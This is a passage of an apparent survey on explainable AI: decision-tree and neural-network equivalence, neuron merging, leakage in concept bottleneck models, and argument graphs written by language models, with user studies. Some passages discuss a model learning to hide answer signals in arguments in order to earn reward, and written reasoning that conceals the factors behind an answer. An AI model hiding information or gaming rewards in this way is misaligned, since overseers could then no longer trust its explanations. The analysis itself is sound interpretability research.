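Translating a decision tree into a neural network is much easier than translating a network into a tree. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) proves that a three-layer network can compute the same function as any given decision tree. The network's first layer has one neuron for each test in the tree, so a complete tree of height 10 needs 1,023 neurons in that layer. The paper also proves the converse, but only for three-layer networks whose weights and activations meet strict conditions that ordinary training doesn't impose. *Editable XAI* (2026) turns a tree that a user has written into a network with the same structure. The tree describes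 that network exactly at first, but may no longer do so if further training changes the weights.

"Equivalent" can also mean only that a tree reproduces a particular set of the network's decisions. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) aims for this narrower equivalence, treating each decision the network has made as a path. Such a tree could still differ from the network on an input outside that set.

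### Merging neurons to make the graph smaller

SpArX is a method for making Potyka's graphs small enough to read. *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks* (Peacock, Mansi and colleagues, 2025) describes how SpArX groups the hidden neurons in each layer by how similar their activations are. It merges each group into one neuron by averaging the biases and weights, then translates the smaller network into a QBAF. The translation is exact, so any error comes from the merging.

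Suppose one hidden neuron responds to late payments, with a weight of 4 and a bias of −2, and another responds to high debt with the same weight and bias. Most applicants have both problems or neither, so the two neurons usually have the same activation, and SpArX merges them. The merged neuron has a weight of 2 for each input and a bias of −2.

| Applicant | Late-payment neuron | Debt neuron | Merged neuron |
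|---|---|---|---|
| Both problems | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Neither problem | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Late payments only | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The merged neuron is exactly right for the common cases. For the applicant who has only late payments, it is wrong about both of the neurons it replaced. Even for someone with both problems, the graph can no longer show whether the network's refusal depended on her late payments, her debt or both.

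Peacock and colleagues measured how much merging arguments changes their ranking by importance. They trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 10 to 100 neurons on four datasets. They calculated the gradient of the output for every argument before and after merging, and averaged the original gradients within each merged group to compare them with the gradients after merging. The table shows how many of the ten highest-scoring arguments stayed in the top ten as merging increased.

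| Dataset | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 63% | 64% | 75% |
| Diabetes | 87% | 71% | 49% |
| Cancer | 86% | 68% | 47% |
| COMPAS | 93% | 73% | 53% |

The paper concludes that merging preserves these scores well, and most correlations between the two sets of scores were above 0.9, which supports this. But a bank giving the main reasons for a decision would care most about the top of the ranking, where about half of the arguments changed on three of the datasets at 90%.

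The result for Iris may be better only because so few arguments are left. Iris has four inputs, so after 100 hidden neurons are merged into ten, there are 14 arguments besides the outputs. Two sets of ten chosen at random from those 14 would share about seven arguments on average.

The comparison also misses some of the information lost when neurons are merged. In one of the paper's examples, a group contains neurons with scores of 1 and −2, which average to −0.5. If the merged neuron also scored −0.5, this would count as perfect preservation, even though the graph would no longer show that one of the neurons counted in favour of the output. The scores for individual attacks and supports were preserved less well than those for arguments, although the networks in that test had only 2 to 10 neurons in each hidden layer.

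These measurements apply only to the tested inputs. A limit on the error for every input would be more useful, and it is easy to calculate for a logistic output. The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so if merging changes the total that reaches the output by at most ε, it changes the output's strength by at most ε/4. Suppose the bank approves every application above 0.7 and the smaller graph gives one a strength of 0.85. If ε is at most 0.4, the original network's output must be at least 0.75, so the application is approved under either model.

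This limit is often too loose to be useful with the weights of real networks. In Peacock and colleagues' example Iris network, one neuron connects to an output with a weight of about 12. If merging changed that neuron's activation by 0.05, the output could change by up to 0.15. With ten such neurons the limit would be 1.5, which is larger than any possible change, since the output always lies between 0 and 1.

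## When another model supplies the features or the arguments

In some systems, a neural network supplies the features or arguments, and a decision tree or argument graph makes the decisions. Such a tree or graph differs from a surrogate, which describes another model's decisions. For example, a bank's network might read an applicant's scanned payslips and output the probability that she has a permanent job. A decision tree would then test that probability along with her debts.

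If x is the application, g the network and h the tree, the decision is h(g(x)). The applicant's path through the tree is faithful by construction to how h used the values from g, but it doesn't show how g produced them. If the network misread a payslip, the path could correctly record that the tree received a low probability of a permanent job, even though the applicant has one.

### Concept bottleneck models

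A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that makes its predictions from features that people have named. One network, the concept predictor, turns raw input such as a photograph of a bird into concepts such as "solid breast pattern". It learns to do this from examples that people have labelled with the right concepts. A label predictor, which can be a decision tree, then predicts the species from the concepts alone.

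A hard model gives the label predictor a yes or no for each concept, while a soft model gives it a probability. In sequential training, the network learns the concepts first, and the label predictor then learns from its outputs. In joint training, the two learn together, so training can adjust the concept scores to improve the final prediction.

Soft scores can carry information beyond the concept they are named for, which researchers call leakage. For example, the bank's network might assign a 0.98 probability of having a permanent job to permanent employees of large companies and 0.85 to those of small companies, because large companies' payslips look more alike. A tree that tests whether this probability is above 0.9 would then separate permanent employees by the size of their employer, even though the path is labelled only with permanent employment.

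### Predicting odd and even digits from useless concepts

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested a case where the concepts should have been useless. The task was to predict whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so a classifier that used their true values could only guess and would be right 50% of the time.

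They used sequential training, so the concept predictor learned nothing about odd and even numbers. The predictor, a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, output a probability for each concept. They then froze it and trained a second network of the same design to predict odd or even from those two probabilities. The second network was right on 69% of the test images.

The probabilities were useful because they depended on how far each image was from the network's boundary between "4" and "not 4". A handwritten 9 usually looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so small differences in the score can help to tell digits apart. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the scores for "4" and "5" both correlated with the images' positions along the main direction in which they varied (−0.72 and −0.67). Predictions based only on an image's position along that direction were right 86% of the time.

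If a decision tree had made the final prediction, its paths would have recorded its computation exactly, as tests on the scores for "4" and "5". But a reader who took those names literally would have concluded that being a 4 helps to show whether a digit is odd, even though the dataset has no 4s.

Joint training can hide even more information in the concept scores. In another experiment, the outcome was positive if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had scores for only two of them. With true yes-or-no values for those two concepts, the best possible AUC (the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one) is 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried a great deal of information about the missing concept.

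### Repairs for leakage

Mahinpei and colleagues tested two other repairs. The first gave the model an extra, unnamed score for whatever the named concepts missed, but this score did not reliably match the missing concept, and leakage continued. The second, concept whitening, removes correlations between the concept scores. But the researchers could still predict each concept from the parts of the model meant for other concepts, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

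A more direct repair is to pass on only a yes or no. This removes the difference between 0.85 and 0.98, but it also removes real uncertainty, which can matter if a photograph is blurred. The compromise described in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) is to run the concept predictor several times with different neurons switched off at random, turn each result into a yes or no, and average them. On artificial data, this brought accuracy down to about 50%, as it should when the concepts are uninformative. But the average is still a graded number, so it could carry extra information about cases where the runs disagree.

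Even yes-or-no concepts can leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless concepts captured more about the images than people might expect. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million groups of images, so a tree can use a combination of answers to represent something that none of the concepts describes.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, confine leakage to marked parts of a tree instead of trying to eliminate it. They first train a tree on the true yes-or-no concepts. They then try to split each leaf further using the probabilities of the concepts already on its path, keeping the same minimum number of cases per leaf. If a leaf can now split, the probabilities must contain information that the yes-or-no values lack.

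In the bird data, the yes-or-no concepts can't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The extended tree separates them by testing whether the probability of a solid breast pattern is below 70%. Because the extension is marked, a reader knows that the concept's name may not fully describe what this test measures.

The table shows how often their trees predicted correctly. The datasets cover handwritten digits described by shape, birds with 45 of 112 concepts available, and the survival of intensive-care patients.

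| Dataset | Yes-or-no concepts | Probabilities in marked extensions | Probabilities throughout | Marked extensions, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 47.2% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 83.2% |
| Birds | 46.5% | 47.4% | 55.6% | 56.6% |
| Patients | 81.7% | 82.1% | 83.1% | 82.6% |

Joint training raised accuracy on digits from 47.2% to 83.2%, even though the network's accuracy on the concepts fell from 89.9% to 83.4%. The concept scores were evidently carrying information about the digit beyond the concepts they were meant to represent. The gain on birds is harder to interpret, because the concept predictor gets about two of each bird's 45 concepts wrong, and a tree trained on its outputs can learn to allow for those errors, while a tree trained on the true concepts cannot.

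Ragkousis and Parbhoo also report a fidelity of 100% for the explanations from their sequentially trained trees, including the tree that uses probabilities throughout. This is correct, but a tree's rules always reproduce its own predictions, so perfect fidelity can't reveal leakage. Accurate concept predictions can't rule it out either, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. A better test is to train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the second performs better, the predicted concepts probably carry extra information.

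*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns this idea into scores that measure how much extra information each concept carries about the outcome and about other concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs on such measures, using one training run of each. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052 for extra information about the outcome, two more elaborate designs scored about 0.10 and 0.11, and a design called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the outcome from the image and not from its concepts, which means that its concepts don't explain its predictions.

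### Arguments written by a language model

A large language model (LLM) can supply arguments the way a concept predictor supplies features. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, call their version ArgLLMs. Given a claim, the LLM writes one argument for it and one against it. A deeper version adds an argument for and an argument against each of those, making seven arguments including the claim. The LLM then gives each argument a base score, and the DF-QuAD formula calculates the claim's final strength. The system answers "true" if the strength is above 0.5.

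The claim's own base score can stay at a neutral 0.5 or come from the LLM. With a neutral start and one argument on each side, the final strength is above 0.5 exactly when the supporting argument has the higher score, so the formula only compares two numbers.

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on 500 claims from each of three datasets, with half the claims true and half false. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical exam questions. They compared ArgLLMs with asking the LLM directly, asking it for a confidence score, and asking it to write out its reasoning before it answers (chain of thought). The table shows accuracy for four of the eight LLMs, with ArgLLMs using one argument for and one against each claim.

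| Dataset and LLM | Direct question | Confidence score | Chain of thought | ArgLLM, neutral start | ArgLLM, LLM's start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim: Mixtral | 77% | 77% | 76% | 72% | 81% |
| TruthfulClaim: GPT-3.5 | 70% | 73% | 74% | 60% | 73% |
| TruthfulClaim: GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| StrategyClaim: Mixtral | 68% | 67% | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| StrategyClaim: GPT-3.5 | 73% | 70% | 72% | 56% | 70% |
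| StrategyClaim: GPT-4o mini | 77% | 74% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| MedClaim: Mixtral | 60% | 62% | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| MedClaim: GPT-3.5 | 67% | 57% | 67% | 56% | 57% |
| MedClaim: GPT-4o mini | 74% | 71% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| MedClaim: GPT-4o | 85% | 82% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

The ArgLLM paper concludes that ArgLLMs perform comparably with chain of thought. That is fair for the version in which the LLM scores the claim itself, but in this version the LLM's own opinion of the claim also affects the result. With GPT-3.5, this version has the same accuracy on all three datasets as asking the LLM for a confidence score, and with GPT-4o mini it has the same accuracy on two. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the two methods give the same verdict on each claim, but it suggests that the arguments seldom corrected a wrong answer.

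The formula makes this likely. If the LLM gives a claim a base score of 0.8, the attack must be stronger than the support by at least 0.375 to bring the claim down to 0.5. Freedman and colleagues use the example claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking argument scores 0.70, and the claim's final score is 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, this implies a base score of about 0.71, so the answer was already "true" before the system counted either argument.

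### What a user can change

Someone who disagrees with the verdict can edit the graph. Freedman and colleagues prove two properties, which they call contestability. An argument is "pro" if the route from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd.

- Raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never increases it.
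- Adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

Both follow from the shape of the graph. Under DF-QuAD, making a supporter stronger can't weaken the argument it supports, and making an attacker stronger can't strengthen its target. Each attack on the route therefore reverses the direction of the effect, and a second attack restores it. This requires the graph to be a tree, in which every argument has only one route to the claim. The argument about an applicant's new job, which supported arguments on both sides of the loan decision, would break this condition.

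The guarantee allows an edit to have no effect. Under DF-QuAD, if a claim already has a supporter of strength 1, adding another does not change the claim's strength. Freedman and colleagues report that Quadratic Energy satisfies a stricter version that rules this out.

In one of their examples, Mixtral wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a base score of 0.9. A user who noticed the argument's fallacy could reverse the verdict by lowering the score to 0.5. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a website where people can make such changes with a slider, add their own arguments, or upload documents for the LLM to use. The formula responds in the same way to a mistaken edit, so contestability lets users change the verdict without making it more likely to be true.

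### Argument graphs built from medical guidelines

Editing an ArgLLM's graph corrects one verdict, but the LLM may repeat the mistake on the next claim. Dejl and colleagues address this with ArgEval, which reuses its graphs. They tested it on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines.

An LLM first reads the guidelines and lists the possible treatments. For each treatment, it writes a general graph of arguments for and against, and gives each argument a base score and a condition. One argument against surgery, for example, applies only if the tumour involves critical areas of the brain or the patient's score for everyday functioning is below 50. When a patient's description arrives, the LLM extracts the relevant facts. A program deletes every argument whose condition fails, together with the arguments below it, and DF-QuAD scores the treatment from the remaining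 arguments.

The test cases were 360 invented patients, covering every combination of chosen values for age, a genetic marker, everyday functioning, tumour location and sex. Nine treatments per patient gave 3,240 recommendations to check against rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The table shows how many scores from each of the two LLMs matched the right label.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
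|---|---|---|
| LLM asked directly | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| ArgLLMs adapted to this task, best of four versions | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| ArgEval, best of eight versions | 84.9% | 88.2% |
| ArgEval, worst of eight versions | 44.3% | 62.8% |

ArgEval's best versions are competitive, and even the version that generated the most text produced less than half as much as the LLM did when asked directly. But a hospital would have to choose a version before seeing these results, and the gap between the best and worst versions is very large.

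The measure is also lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended", and 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended", so a score of exactly 0.5 matches every label if the end points count. In the versions with a neutral start, a treatment gets exactly that score when none of its arguments apply to the patient, which might partly explain why those versions usually did better. Dejl and colleagues also measured how well each method ranked the treatments, which is harder to do well on by chance, and the best versions of ArgEval did well on that too.

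To test the value of editing, they took a version that matched 80.1% of labels and corrected its mistakes for one patient, for whom it had ranked high-dose radiotherapy and surgery too high. They adjusted the base scores of the arguments about the high dose and rewrote the descriptions of two facts about surgery that the LLM had failed to extract. The share of matching labels across all patients rose to 87.8%.

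This is an advantage over correcting cases one at a time, although the test favours it. The invented patients differ in only a few facts, so a third of them have a tumour in the thalamus, where the mistake about surgery occurred. The contestability proof also covers only part of the repair. It shows which way new base scores will move a treatment's strength, but nobody can prove in advance how an LLM will respond to a rewritten description.

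### Testing the claim of faithfulness

Dejl and colleagues describe explanations from ArgEval, ArgLLMs and a related system, ArgRAG, as "faithful by construction". ArgRAG builds its graph from documents it retrieves for each claim. At its strongest, "faithful by construction" means that the LLM's computations can affect the verdict only through the graph. If two LLMs produced the same graph with the same scores, the verdict would be the same. Anyone can recalculate the verdict from the graph and work out beforehand how an edit would change it.

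Freedman and colleagues compare this to the way a decision tree's rules explain the tree, and the comparison is accurate for the step from graph to verdict.

The guarantee fails for the step from claim to graph. A tree's path guarantees the same prediction for every input that meets its conditions. An ArgLLM generates a new graph for each claim, so its explanation guarantees nothing about any other claim. Even the same claim may get a different answer if it is run again, because Freedman and colleagues used settings that make the LLM's output vary between runs. ArgEval comes closer to a tree because, once its general graphs exist, any two patients with the same extracted facts get the same scores. Those facts are therefore a sufficient reason for the recommendation. However, the guarantee applies only to the facts the LLM extracted, which may not match the patient's file.

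The graph also doesn't show why the LLM wrote these arguments and not others, or why it scored one at 0.9. DF-QuAD doesn't use the text, so a false argument with a score of 0.9 counts as much as a true one with the same score. An LLM that would have rejected a claim anyway might write a weak argument for it and give the opposing argument a high score. The verdict would still follow from the graph, even though the LLM's answer had shaped the graph. Comparing the verdict with the LLM's direct answer would show how often the two differ, but not whether the answer shaped the graph.

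ArgRAG's choice of documents is also hidden. *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026) objects that such systems add an argument graph after retrieval without making the retrieval interpretable. An applicant could check every argument taken from the retrieved documents and never learn of an argument in another document that would have changed the result.

Training an LLM for this role could make the problem worse. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, train one model to write arguments and another to score them, and they add "uncertain" as a third verdict. They fix the claim's base score at 0.5, so the LLM can't score the claim directly. But the model that writes the arguments gets its full reward whenever the claim's strength ends up in the right range, whether or not the arguments are true. As with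 joint training of concepts, the model could learn to convey the answer in ways a reader wouldn't notice, such as wording that reliably gets a high score. The paper doesn't show that this happens, and the method did beat earlier argumentative systems on two datasets.

### Whether the scores and links are stable

If an argument's score depends on its wording, a paraphrase could change the verdict. With a neutral start and scores of 0.70 and 0.65, a shift of 0.06 is enough. Freedman and colleagues evidently see this as a risk, because their 2026 training method includes an optional penalty for giving different scores to paraphrases of the same argument. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to obtain the scores and found that simply asking the LLM led to better verdicts than much more complex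 methods. But a method can be accurate on average while its individual scores vary, so this result doesn't show that the scores stay the same under paraphrase.

Most evidence on rewording concerns answers rather than argument scores. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two small LLMs lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when science questions were paraphrased. Stronger models seem less affected. On one set of questions in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Llama-3 8B got 26.2% of paraphrases wrong after answering the original correctly, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4.1. Scores may well be less stable than answers, since a score can move from 0.7 to 0.6 while the model still classifies the argument as good.

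Smaller judgements appear more reproducible than sweeping ones. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs rank the arguments in 300 debates. When the LLMs ranked the arguments directly, any two typically disagreed on the order of about a third of all pairs of arguments. When each LLM instead scored how strongly every argument attacked every other, and a fixed formula turned those scores into a ranking, the figure fell to just under a fifth.

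This supports building a graph before reaching a verdict. But agreement alone doesn't show that the links are right, because a formula that ignored the LLMs would produce perfect agreement. And if a fifth of pairs still swap order, the choice of LLM affects the explanation.

A link can also be labelled as an attack when it is really a support, or the reverse. An ArgLLM prompts a language model for an attacking argument and treats any reply as an attack. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026), an LLM labelled the links between arguments in existing debates. Of the attacks it found, 17.8% were between arguments by the same person, and 14.9% of the supports were between arguments by different people. Some of these could be genuine, since people do concede points, but many are probably mistakes. A method that also used the model's internal probabilities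 for each label reduced the figures to 7.2% and 1.1%.

Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested whether another LLM could check such graphs. They took correct argument graphs that people had drawn for 112 short texts and added structural errors, such as missing fields and circular support. The reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, caught at least 93% of each type of error in all three of its attempts. It also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict on about 6% of the correct graphs changed when it checked them again.

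It flagged problems most often in graphs with exceptions, which are premises that block an argument. It sometimes treated an exception as support for the argument it was meant to block, the kind of mistake that a checker of attacks and supports would need to catch.

An ordinary program found every structural error in about a millisecond per graph and never flagged a correct graph. Bąba and Chudziak therefore recommend using exact checks first and LLMs only for what remains. But an exact check can't determine whether a sentence labelled as an attack opposes the claim, because that depends on what the sentence means. They note that in systems like ArgLLMs, the base scores and the signs of the links "are never checked".

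### How this differs from chain of thought

With chain of thought, an LLM writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer. The reasoning is part of the input when the LLM generates the answer, so it can influence the result, but no rule determines which answer must follow. The LLM could write three reasons to approve a loan and then refuse it. A user who deleted one of the reasons would have to run the model again to see whether the answer changed.

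Dejl and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) as evidence that a model's written reasoning can leave out factors that affected its answer. For example, a bank's LLM might be influenced by an applicant's neighbourhood but mention only her income. In an argument graph, the neighbourhood can affect the final calculation only through an argument, a link or a score. But the LLM might score the argument about her income 0.8 instead of 0.6 because of where she lives, and the graph would show only the 0.8.

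The graph therefore limits where an undisclosed influence can enter, and it gives the applicant a specific number to dispute. In ArgEval, however, that number comes from a chain of thought, because both LLMs wrote out reasoning before responding, including when they assigned base scores. If an oncologist asked why an argument against radiotherapy had a particular score, the best available record would be that reasoning, and no rule ties it to the score.

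## Whether people can follow a faithful explanation

A faithful explanation does little to help an applicant who can't follow it. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. He argues that no family of models is interpretable in itself by that standard, because a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to work through than a compact neural network.

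He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective but thinks human cognition is limited enough that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since three orders of magnitude separate a tree with 15 tests, which fits on a page, from one with 15,000.

### One path or the whole tree

A tree's size can grow much faster than the length of its paths, so Lipton suggests two versions of simulatability, one for the whole model and one for a single prediction. The table compares two trees in which every test has two branches and every path runs to the full depth.

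| | Depth 4 | Depth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on one path | 4 | 15 |
| Tests in the whole tree | 15 | 32,767 |
| Leaves | 16 | 32,768 |

A path in the deeper tree is less than four times as long as one in the shallower tree, but the deeper tree has about 2,000 times as many leaves. At ten seconds per rule, a person could read all the rules of the shallower tree in under three minutes. Reading those of the deeper tree would take 91 hours, and the reader would also have to remember the earlier rules while reading the later ones.

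*Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) compares trees with generalised additive models, which fit a separate curve for each feature and add up the results. Every prediction uses all the curves, so an explanation of one prediction is as large as an explanation of the whole model.

A reader can make mistakes even when following a single path. If she takes the correct branch 98% of the time at each test, she will reach the correct leaf about 92% of the time after four tests but only 74% of the time after 15.

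### How well people trace a model

Recent experiments with trees are small. *ReShap* (2026) showed 50 people situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man along with a decision tree, and asked which action the tree would choose. It recorded accuracy, response time and trust. But each person did only four trials, and the study included no other kind of model, so it can't show whether trees are easier to follow than others.

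The best comparison is an older one, from *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019). Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and analysed answers from the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and reported that they had really tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability) and a very small neural network. The data had two to five numerical features and were artificial, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

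The participants first worked out the model's answer for one input, then said what it would be after a small change to that input. The researchers balanced the questions so that guessing would be right half the time on each task, and right on both tasks about a quarter of the time.

| Model | First input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
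| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Trees did clearly better than the other two. But nearly a quarter of the participants got the first answer wrong, even though they had the whole tree in front of them and only had to follow it. If everyone who couldn't follow the tree guessed, only about 54% traced it correctly.

The comparison also partly reflects how the researchers presented the models. They drew the tree as a diagram and turned the other two models into arithmetic worksheets. When the input changed, people could trace the tree again, but the worksheets showed their earlier calculations and had no blanks for new ones. To get an exact answer from the network, people would have had to redo the sums elsewhere.

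Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to reach each answer, about three per test for a tree. In their example, reaching a leaf at depth 5 takes 17 operations and reaching one at depth 10 takes 32. As the count rose, people took longer on both tasks. Their accuracy fell clearly only for trees, whose counts also varied most between inputs. Some people spent over half an hour on a network.

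Studies of other rule-based models have found mixed effects of longer explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment in which 100 people were slower and less satisfied when explanations were longer or repeated the same variable, as the paths of deep trees can. However, Slack and colleagues describe six studies of decision sets, with a total of 900 people, in which complexity slowed people down without significantly reducing their accuracy. People may cope with a complicated explanation by spending longer on it, if they have the time and motivation.

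The format is a separate choice, because a designer can often present the same decisions as a table, a tree or a set of rules. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues tested these formats on inexperienced users to compare them. Another 2011 study, by Allahyari and Lavesson and cited by Slack and colleagues, found that people rated trees as more understandable than rules. Such ratings don't measure whether people can trace a decision correctly, though, because a person can find a diagram clear and still take the wrong branch.

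### When seeing the model makes its mistakes harder to correct

People might want to follow a model so that they can catch its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps them do this. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model.

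The model was a linear formula that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. One version used two features and the other used eight. Some people saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and the two versions made the same prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

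In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they were no more likely to follow its predictions on ordinary apartments than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On average, people would have done better to copy the model than to adjust its answers.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added the full amount for every bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms there were. People who saw the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who didn't. Their estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms were also further from the actual sale price than the other group's.

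A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to those in the rest of the country, gave similar results. In the third, people estimated every price themselves before learning about the model, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage.

The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and that people who could work out the model's price might anchor on it. In the fourth experiment, they removed one source of anchoring by no longer asking people to guess the model's prediction, and they warned half of the participants that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula did worse again without the warning, but there was no significant difference with it. This supports the idea that the formula distracted people, though the warning may have helped for other reasons.

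These experiments used a linear formula and members of the public, so they don't show that a decision tree would distract a loan officer in the same way. But a similar problem could arise if a tree priced the unusual apartment using only its number of bathrooms and floor area. The path wouldn't include bedrooms, so someone checking it line by line might not think about them.

### Whether people read argument graphs as intended

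There is less evidence for argument graphs. In *A Little of That Human Touch*, Rago promotes argumentation as a human-like way to explain AI, but he writes that user studies still need to validate its professed advantages for users. In a 2021 study he describes, he and his colleagues explained film recommendations as text, as a table or as a conversation. All three formats improved participants' understanding of the recommender and their trust in it, and participants disagreed about which they preferred. The increase in trust is weak evidence here, since a plausible but unfaithful explanation could also increase trust.

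Other researchers have tested whether people reason as the formal rules require. In *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022), 96 people judged the strength of arguments. One group saw only text, and the other saw the same text with a graph of the attacks. The study checked four principles, including void precedence, under which an unattacked argument is stronger than an attacked one. People followed some principles much more than others, but the group with the graph followed the principles better and more consistently.

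*Human Compliance with Computational Argumentation Principles* (Teovanović, Vesic and Yun, 2025) repeated and extended this work and confirmed only part of it. Graphs again helped people follow the original principles but not the new ones. One of the new principles was simple reinstatement, which concerns an argument whose attacker is itself under attack. The applicant in the loan officer's file won her case by simple reinstatement, and dispute trees also depend on it. A short tutorial improved performance on several principles, and people who saw no graph did better if they drew one themselves. A bank that sends out argument graphs may therefore have to teach its customers how to read them.

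People may also accept arguments by a different rule from the one the software uses. Cramer and Guillaume showed people twelve frameworks of three to eight arguments, each presented as both text and a graph, and asked which arguments they accepted. The grounded rule and CF2 predicted the answers best. CF2 chooses which arguments to accept within each cycle of attacks before it moves on to the arguments downstream. Some participants used a simpler strategy, and the grounded rule predicted their answers very well.

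These two rules can give different results. When the two valuers attacked each other's figures for a house, the grounded rule did not accept the house as security for the loan. CF2 would accept it, because whichever valuer is right, the house is worth more than the loan. Two customers who each follow a different rule could therefore read the same faithful graph correctly and expect opposite verdicts.

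The newest studies use graphs of a language model's reasoning. These graphs mostly show how one step leads to the next, not which argument defeats which. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), 18 graduate students answered questions about the reasoning of four language models. They saw the reasoning as twelve separate attempts with a vote count, as a debate, or as a single graph that merged the steps. They answered 82% of the questions correctly with either the graph or the vote count, and 79% with the debate. The graph took 0.9 points less effort than the vote count on a five-point scale. However, with only 36 trials per format, the study could have detected only a large difference in understanding.

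*Graphionale* (2026) also compares text with graphs. In its preliminary study, ten people from the researchers' institution tried both and sketched improvements. All ten used language models every day, so their preferences may not match a loan applicant's.

### Whether argument graphs are smaller than trees

Supporters of argument graphs sometimes point to their small size instead. *A novel structured argumentation framework for improved explainability of classification tasks* (Rizzo and Longo, 2023) converts decision trees into extended argumentative decision graphs (xADGs) that give the same predictions. Each branch of the tree becomes an argument with one condition. A program then shrinks the graph by merging arguments that play the same role and turning attacks into conditions. For example, if "new customer" attacks "flag 3, so review", the program can delete the attacker and rewrite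 the other argument as "flag 3 and not a new customer, so review".

The table gives approximate averages over 100 runs on each dataset.

| Dataset | Nodes in tree | Tests per path | Arguments in graph | Attacks | Conditions per argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ratings | 27 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| Census income | 27 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Bank marketing | 15 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
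| Heart attack complications | 15 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Comparing the number of arguments with the number of nodes makes the graphs look too small, because an argument can contain several conditions while a node contains only one test. On car ratings, the graph has about 23 conditions and nine attacks, while the tree has 26 branches. On bank marketing, the graph has about 16 conditions and two attacks, while the tree has 14 branches. The graph is far smaller than the tree only on the heart attack data. Part of that difference probably comes from a step that removes tests whose results all lead to the same prediction, and anyone could remove those tests from the tree too.

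A reader can get a decision tree's prediction from a single path, but an argument in an argumentation graph may lose to an attacker even when its conditions hold, so the reader has to check the attacks too. Rizzo and Longo did not test their graphs on people, and they say the size comparison doesn't settle which is easier to understand. They think the graph's main advantage is that an expert can add an argument anywhere in it, while a tree restricts where new knowledge can go.

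### Reading purposes into an explanation

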